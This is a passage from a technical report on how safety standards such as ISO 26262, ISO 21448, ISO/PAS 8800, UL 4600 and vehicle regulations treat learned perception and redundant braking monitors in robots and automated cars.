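The sensor has to detect an approaching person early enough for the robot to sit down before she reaches it. If the robot needs 0.3 seconds to respond and 2 seconds to sit down, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 3.7 metres in that time. The sensor therefore has to detect her at least that far away, even if the robot is standing still.

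A controlled stop also depends on the robot's balance controller, which in many legged robots is now a neural network trained by trial and error in simulation. Even if a laser scanner with no learned components detects a person in time, the robot could fall on them if the network fails while the robot is sitting down. A wheeled robot can brake without using a learned controller, but a legged robot's learned controller becomes part of the safety function, at usage level A1, unless a simpler controller can lower the robot or its joints have enough mechanical resistance to slow its collapse.

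ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Until it is finished, designers can keep people out of falling range, for example with a fence or with a scanner that triggers the controlled stop well before anyone comes close.

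## Requirements for road vehicles

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, regulates how engineers develop a system and justify its design. It sets no limit on missed detections, whereas companies that build warehouse robots can buy laser scanners that must meet such a limit under another standard. Whether a car needs a non-learned sensing path therefore depends on whether engineers can justify the design without one.

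### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

Engineers rate each hazard on three scales: severity from S1 to S3, exposure (how often the situation occurs) from E1 to E4, and controllability (how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm) from C1 to C3. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) reproduces the table that turns these ratings into an integrity level, from ASIL A to ASIL D. The level depends only on the sum of the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

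If a driverless car in a city fails to brake for a pedestrian, the ratings are S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability, which add up to 10 and give ASIL D. An attentive driver would often brake in time, which might lower the controllability rating to C2 and the result to ASIL C. Removing the driver therefore raises the level. Developers can lower it again by limiting where the car drives, for example to sunny, dry regions. ISO 26262 warns against dividing driving into situations so narrow that their low exposure ratings make the level inappropriately low.

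Everything that helps to meet a safety requirement takes on that requirement's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) calls this ASIL inheritance. If a neural network is the only component that detects pedestrians, it inherits ASIL D.

### Splitting a requirement between two channels

ASIL decomposition lets developers lower the inherited level by giving the same requirement to two channels. The table shows the splits in the 2011 edition, which are unchanged in the current 2018 edition.

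| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |
| B | A + A, or B + QM |
| A | A + QM |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the levels in every split add up to the original level. Engineers keep the original level in brackets, so B(D) means a channel built to ASIL B to meet part of an ASIL D requirement.

The 2011 ISO text sets two main conditions for a split. First, the channels must be "sufficiently independent"; otherwise both keep the original level. Second, "each decomposed safety requirement shall comply with the initial safety requirement by itself". *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* describes "incomplete" redundancy, in which each sensor preserves only part of the information the car needs. A camera that reads traffic lights and a lidar that measures distance can compensate for each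 other in some situations, but neither meets the whole requirement alone, so this pairing does not justify a split.

Splitting reduces the rigour of the development process for a channel, but the complete design must still meet the ASIL D targets for random hardware failures.

### A learned driving stack with a braking monitor

Suppose the car must not hit a stationary obstacle in its lane, and this requirement is rated ASIL D. A learned stack drives the car, and a separate monitor can brake it using its own lidar and a fixed distance rule.

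With an equal split, B(D) + B(D), both channels need ASIL B. The lidar rule could plausibly reach it, because its software is short and has a specification. The learned stack has more difficulty, because nobody has an exhaustive specification of a pedestrian in an image, and ISO 26262 presupposes one, as *Connected Dependability Cage* points out. An equal split therefore lowers the requirement on the network from ASIL D to ASIL B, but the main problem, the missing specification, remains.

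Under the other split, QM(D) + D(D), the learned stack needs only ordinary quality management, but the monitor has to meet ASIL D all the way from the lidar to the brake command. ISO's text recommends giving the higher level to the checker, since safety mechanisms are usually smaller and simpler than the functions they check. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar case. In its design, a simpler supervisor takes over when the main channel fails. The paper favors transparent algorithms based on physical models for the supervisor, because these are easier to assure and differ from the main channel's software.

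Car sensors commonly reach only ASIL B, so a single lidar may not be enough for an ASIL D monitor. Developers may then split the monitor's requirement between a lidar channel and a radar channel, each rated ASIL B(D). Each channel must be able to trigger braking alone because each has to meet the requirement by itself, even though this causes more false alarms.

Perception Simplex, as published, would not qualify for QM(D) + D(D) under this safety requirement because its safety layer leaves listed obstacles to the learned stack and so doesn't meet the requirement by itself. Developers could narrow the requirement to unlisted obstacles, but the learned stack would then keep ASIL D for the listed ones. They could instead let the monitor brake for any obstacle within the stopping distance, but it would then intervene more often.

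Needless braking needs a separate calculation because ISO requires developers to consider each safety requirement individually. Two channels that can both brake provide redundancy against missed obstacles but not against needless hard braking, which either channel can cause alone. If needless hard braking is rated ASIL C, both channels inherit ASIL C for it, including a learned stack that needs only QM for missed obstacles. Developers can avoid this by adding an independent limit on how hard the learned stack may brake, but the limit must still allow hard braking in a real emergency.

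The switch keeps ASIL D in either split because, according to ISO, decomposition generally "does not apply to elements ensuring the channel selection or switching".

Sources disagree about whether ISO 26262 requires a car to keep driving after a failure. *Connected Dependability Cage* states that standards such as ISO 26262 mandate continued safe operation at the highest levels of automation. According to the 2018 control-design paper, however, ISO 26262 tacitly assumes that switching off a faulty function makes the vehicle safe. The standard's 2011 text is closer to the second view, but if switching off cannot prevent the hazard, it requires developers to show that the remaining channels are available enough. A monitor that can only brake may meet this condition on a quiet street but seems unlikely to in the fast lane of a motorway.

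### What the dependent-failure analysis must examine

Developers have to support the claim of independence with a dependent-failure analysis. ISO 26262 sets no numerical threshold for this analysis. Developers look for single root causes that could make both channels fail, and for the links through which those causes could act. Semiconductor Engineering's *Dependent Failure Analysis for Safety Critical IP and SoCs* calls the causes initiators and the links coupling factors. An annex to the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 provides a framework for finding both. The table applies the framework's main categories to the learned stack and braking monitor.

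| Coupling factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Shared resource | One cooling pump serves both computers |
| Shared information | Both channels use one wheel-speed signal |
| Environment | Spray covers the camera lens and the lidar window |
| Shared development | One wrong drawing gives both sensors' mounting positions |
| Identical parts | Both computers use a processor with the same design fault |
| Communication | The learned stack floods the network that carries the monitor's brake command |
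| Unintended interface | A program in the learned stack overwrites the monitor's memory |

Shared information is easy to miss because both channels can perceive the obstacle correctly and still fail. Suppose the car drives at 15 m/s but the wheel-speed signal reads 12 m/s. With half a second of delay and braking at 7.5 m/s², the monitor calculates a stopping distance of

$$12 \times 0.5 + \frac{12^2}{2 \times 7.5} = 15.6 \text{ m},$$

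when the car really needs 22.5 metres. If it waits until the obstacle is 15.6 metres away, the car covers 7.5 metres during the delay and has 8.1 metres left to brake. It hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s, or 37 km/h. The learned planner makes the same mistake from the same signal. Calculating the speed a second time from successive lidar scans would expose the error.

Developers have to prevent each cause, control its effect or show that it leads to a safe state. According to ISO's text, copying a channel is "in general not sufficient for reducing the ASIL", because a systematic fault would affect both copies. Two copies of one network on separate computers would therefore normally keep the original ASIL.

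The independence of diverse networks is harder to judge. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites work in which a vehicle performs decomposition while running, by checking that redundant subsystems are independent and diverse. Such a check can confirm that two networks have different designs, but that alone is weak evidence of independence. In the letter-recognition experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, changing the design hardly reduced the correlation between errors.

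Even a correct dependent-failure analysis can miss glare, because ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and two cameras facing low sun may both be working as designed. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) therefore proposes extending the analysis to limitations of the technology, from the camera, radar and lidar through to the decision-making software. Without that extension, two cameras with separate power supplies and computers could pass as independent even though the same low sun can blind both.

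### ISO 21448: hazards without a malfunction

The current edition "does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems", meaning how well electrical and electronic systems do their job when they have no faults. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this gap under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It uses "functional insufficiency" for a weakness in the design and "triggering condition" for a circumstance that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour.

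For glare, the insufficiency is that the camera saturates in bright light, and the triggering condition is low sun behind a pedestrian. Developers estimate how often this happens and how much harm it could do. They can then change the design, for example by adding a radar or slowing the car when image contrast drops, or keep the car off the road when the sun is low. Afterwards they test whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

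ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Directed tests reduce the known hazardous scenarios, while long drives and varied simulations help find unknown ones. The search for unknown scenarios has no natural end, so developers have to set a target for how much driving without a dangerous failure is enough.

Redundancy can make that target easier to reach. A passage from ISO 21448 on combining two diverse sensors, reproduced in *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025), allows developers to reduce the validation targets for insufficiencies that cause harm only in combination, "subject to independence considerations". If a second sensor misses a share $b$ of the hazards that the first one misses, the first sensor may miss up to $1/b$ times as many hazards as it could alone for the same risk, or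 a hundred times as many if $b$ is 1%. In the nuScenes measurements by Cao and colleagues, which also counted many harmless objects, the lidar network missed about 58% of the objects that the camera network missed. If $b$ were that high for hazards, the first sensor could miss only 1.7 times as many.

The standard doesn't require the second sensor to be free of trained models. A non-learned path would help developers argue for a low $b$ when the misses come from training. In fog, where the misses have a physical cause, a trained network that uses radar might help more than a fixed rule that uses lidar.

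### ISO/PAS 8800: AI components

The two older standards give little detail on some issues with trained models, such as what the training data should contain. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers a component's whole life cycle. Developers derive safety requirements for the model, analyse the dataset for gaps that could cause harm, test the model, and monitor it in use. Before a retrained version is used on the road, they must validate and approve it again. In the earlier example of unlabelled ladders, they should notice during the dataset analysis that two networks would learn the same blind spot.

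The specification covers AI that performs a driving function and also "the use of AI as a safety mechanism", so it accommodates learned monitors. But it doesn't specify what makes one acceptable. Because applications vary and the technology changes quickly, it states that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Developers have to write an assurance argument for their particular project.

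### UL 4600: arguing that redundancy works

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, was first published in 2020. It requires developers to write a safety case, which is an argument that the product is safe, and to have an independent assessor review it. The standard lists topics the safety case must address and common mistakes to avoid, but it does not prescribe a crash rate or a set of sensors.

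A developer who relies on redundancy has to justify the claim that the redundant parts won't fail together. For the braking monitor, the developer might claim in the safety case that the lidar rule catches 99% of the obstacles that the learned stack dangerously misses. The evidence would have to cover common causes of failure, such as fog, shared calibration and software updates, and include joint tests of both channels.

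The developer also has to consider backups that fail unnoticed. If the monitor's lidar fails and the car keeps driving on its learned stack, passengers notice nothing, and the next obstacle the stack misses could cause a crash. The safety case must therefore include evidence that the car detects the loss of a backup and responds to it.

UL 4600 also requires measurements that show whether the safety case's assumptions still hold on the road. For the 99% claim, the developer could count how often later review finds an obstacle that both channels missed. This count is useful because a new version of the learned stack can miss different obstacles than the previous one, as simulations by Terrosi and colleagues showed.

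### Do the standards prohibit learned information in a safety layer?

In their paper on Synergistic Simplex, which lets a safety layer use learned lane boundaries, Bansal and colleagues write that certification standards "prohibit the use of unverifiable ML generated information by the safety layer". They cite ISO 26262 and DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, but don't name a clause in either. In the abstract, they make the weaker claim that designs of this kind typically prohibit it.

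The available wording of ISO 26262 doesn't support a ban on using AI as a safety mechanism. The tables in the 2011 edition mark methods as highly recommended, recommended or neither, with no equivalent of the "not recommended" that IEC 61508 applies to some techniques. The 2011 text adds that a justification based on the listed methods "does not imply a bias for or against methods not listed in the table". Developers may also depart from a requirement if they give a rationale that passes an assessment. ISO/PAS 8800 expressly covers AI as a safety mechanism, which would make little sense if ISO 26262 prohibited that use.

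DO-178C dates from 2011 and doesn't mention machine learning. It requires developers to trace software to requirements and test it against them, which suits hand-written code much better than a neural network's weights. However, the US Federal Aviation Administration recognises it as one acceptable way to show compliance, not the only one.

The claim is more accurate if it covers only unverifiable information. In Synergistic Simplex, a wrong lane boundary can stop the safety layer from braking. Lane detection therefore inherits the safety layer's integrity level, which is ASIL D under QM(D) + D(D). Developers must produce evidence that lane detection meets that level, which they could not do with unverifiable information. So the standards allow learned inputs but place a heavy burden of proof on them. Checking each lane boundary before use, as in certified control, would move part of that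 burden to the checker.

The rules may become clearer, because ISO has circulated a draft to replace the 2018 software part of ISO 26262. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL Solutions predicted that the new edition would arrive in 2027 at the earliest, with updates for AI.

### Binding rules in December 2026

These standards are mostly voluntary, though regulators and courts may refer to them. The binding rules set requirements for the car's behaviour or the manufacturer's evidence, and none of those described below is known to require a particular type of sensor.

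UN Regulation No. 157 has covered automated lane keeping, mainly on motorways, since 2021. A system that drives at up to 60 km/h must detect at least 46 metres ahead. That is enough distance to stop after a half-second delay with fairly gentle braking of 3.7 m/s². The manufacturer may use any sensor to achieve this range. Under the regulation, a single perception malfunction should also not cause a hazardous event, even when no component has failed. This comes close to requiring redundant perception, but the manufacturer decides how to comply and must convince the approval body.

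In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, including a shared validation method, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum held two votes on identical rules. One vote created a regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's approvals. The other created a technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China but doesn't provide for mutual recognition. The forum's secretariat expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

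According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers need a safety management system, a safety case, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They must also show that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring the cars after release. A manufacturer could therefore seek approval for a car with only cameras and learned perception. It would still have to explain what happens when low sun blinds the cameras, and approval would depend partly on how critically the approval body reads the explanation.

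In the United States, the emergency-braking rule FMVSS 127 applies to nearly all new cars and light trucks. Under the version NHTSA issued in 2024, most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply. In the tests, the car must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds of up to 80 km/h without the driver's help, or up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes too weakly. It must also avoid hitting pedestrian dummies, in some tests at up to 65 km/h and in the dark.

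Two further tests check for needless braking. The car drives over a steel plate in one and between two parked cars in the other, and the system must not add braking of 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more in either. Both situations can produce misleading radar echoes. A system that passes can still brake needlessly for other reasons, and a few test drives would almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in 10,000 hours.

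FMVSS 127 also requires the system to detect its own malfunctions, including those caused only by a blocked sensor, and to alert the driver. This addresses one kind of silent failure. Mud on a lens clearly counts as a blockage, but it is less clear whether sun glare on a clean camera does. NHTSA lets manufacturers choose the technology, so a learned camera system without radar can comply if it passes the required tests.

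China is preparing its own mandatory standard for automated driving, which will build on the UN rules with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The standard covers Level 3 systems, which require a driver to take over when requested, and Level 4 systems, which need no driver within their permitted area. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) reports that the standard had been drafted by late June and was awaiting approval.

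These announcements describe minimum safety requirements, standard test scenarios and measures against misuse. They mention neither a compulsory sensor nor a second sensing channel. This is only weak evidence that the standard has neither requirement, because a short announcement could easily leave out a clause on redundancy.

### Production designs with two stacks

Some manufacturers pair a learned driving stack with a separate safety stack, although no binding rule requires it. NVIDIA describes such a design in DRIVE AV, the driver-supervised software that Mercedes-Benz introduced in its CLA. A learned end-to-end model does the main driving by turning sensor data directly into a planned path. What NVIDIA calls a classical safety stack runs in parallel to provide redundancy and keep the car within set limits.

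"Classical" here means that engineers divided the work into separate modules, such as perception and planning, which may still contain trained models. NVIDIA has long used neural networks in its modular perception software, and it doesn't claim that the safety stack is free of them. It also doesn't describe separate sensors for that stack. The CLA has cameras, radars and ultrasonic sensors, and both stacks appear to share them. The design can catch planning errors by the end-to-end model, but it offers less protection if glare or a shared blind spot makes both stacks miss the same pedestrian.

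Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, comes closer to a non-learned processing path. It runs a collision avoidance system alongside its main driving software. One part of this system uses geometric rules to detect obstacles in the vehicle's planned path. Another part, which Zoox calls Safety Net, is a learned model that predicts imminent collisions from the vehicle's surroundings. Zoox's descriptions mention no separate sensors for the collision avoidance system, so a misaligned lidar could mislead both the main software and the geometric check.

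Manufacturers have long published less about the link between the stacks than about the stacks themselves. Törngren and colleagues found in 2018 that the safety reports of Waymo and General Motors described independent collision avoidance but gave little detail about how the cars resolved disagreements between channels. NVIDIA and Zoox don't publish a dependent-failure analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether either design would qualify for a split under ISO 26262. Zoox's analysis would have to show how the geometric check behaves when a lidar is dirty or misaligned or its data arrives late, and whether the learned stack can change the planned path after the check has approved it.
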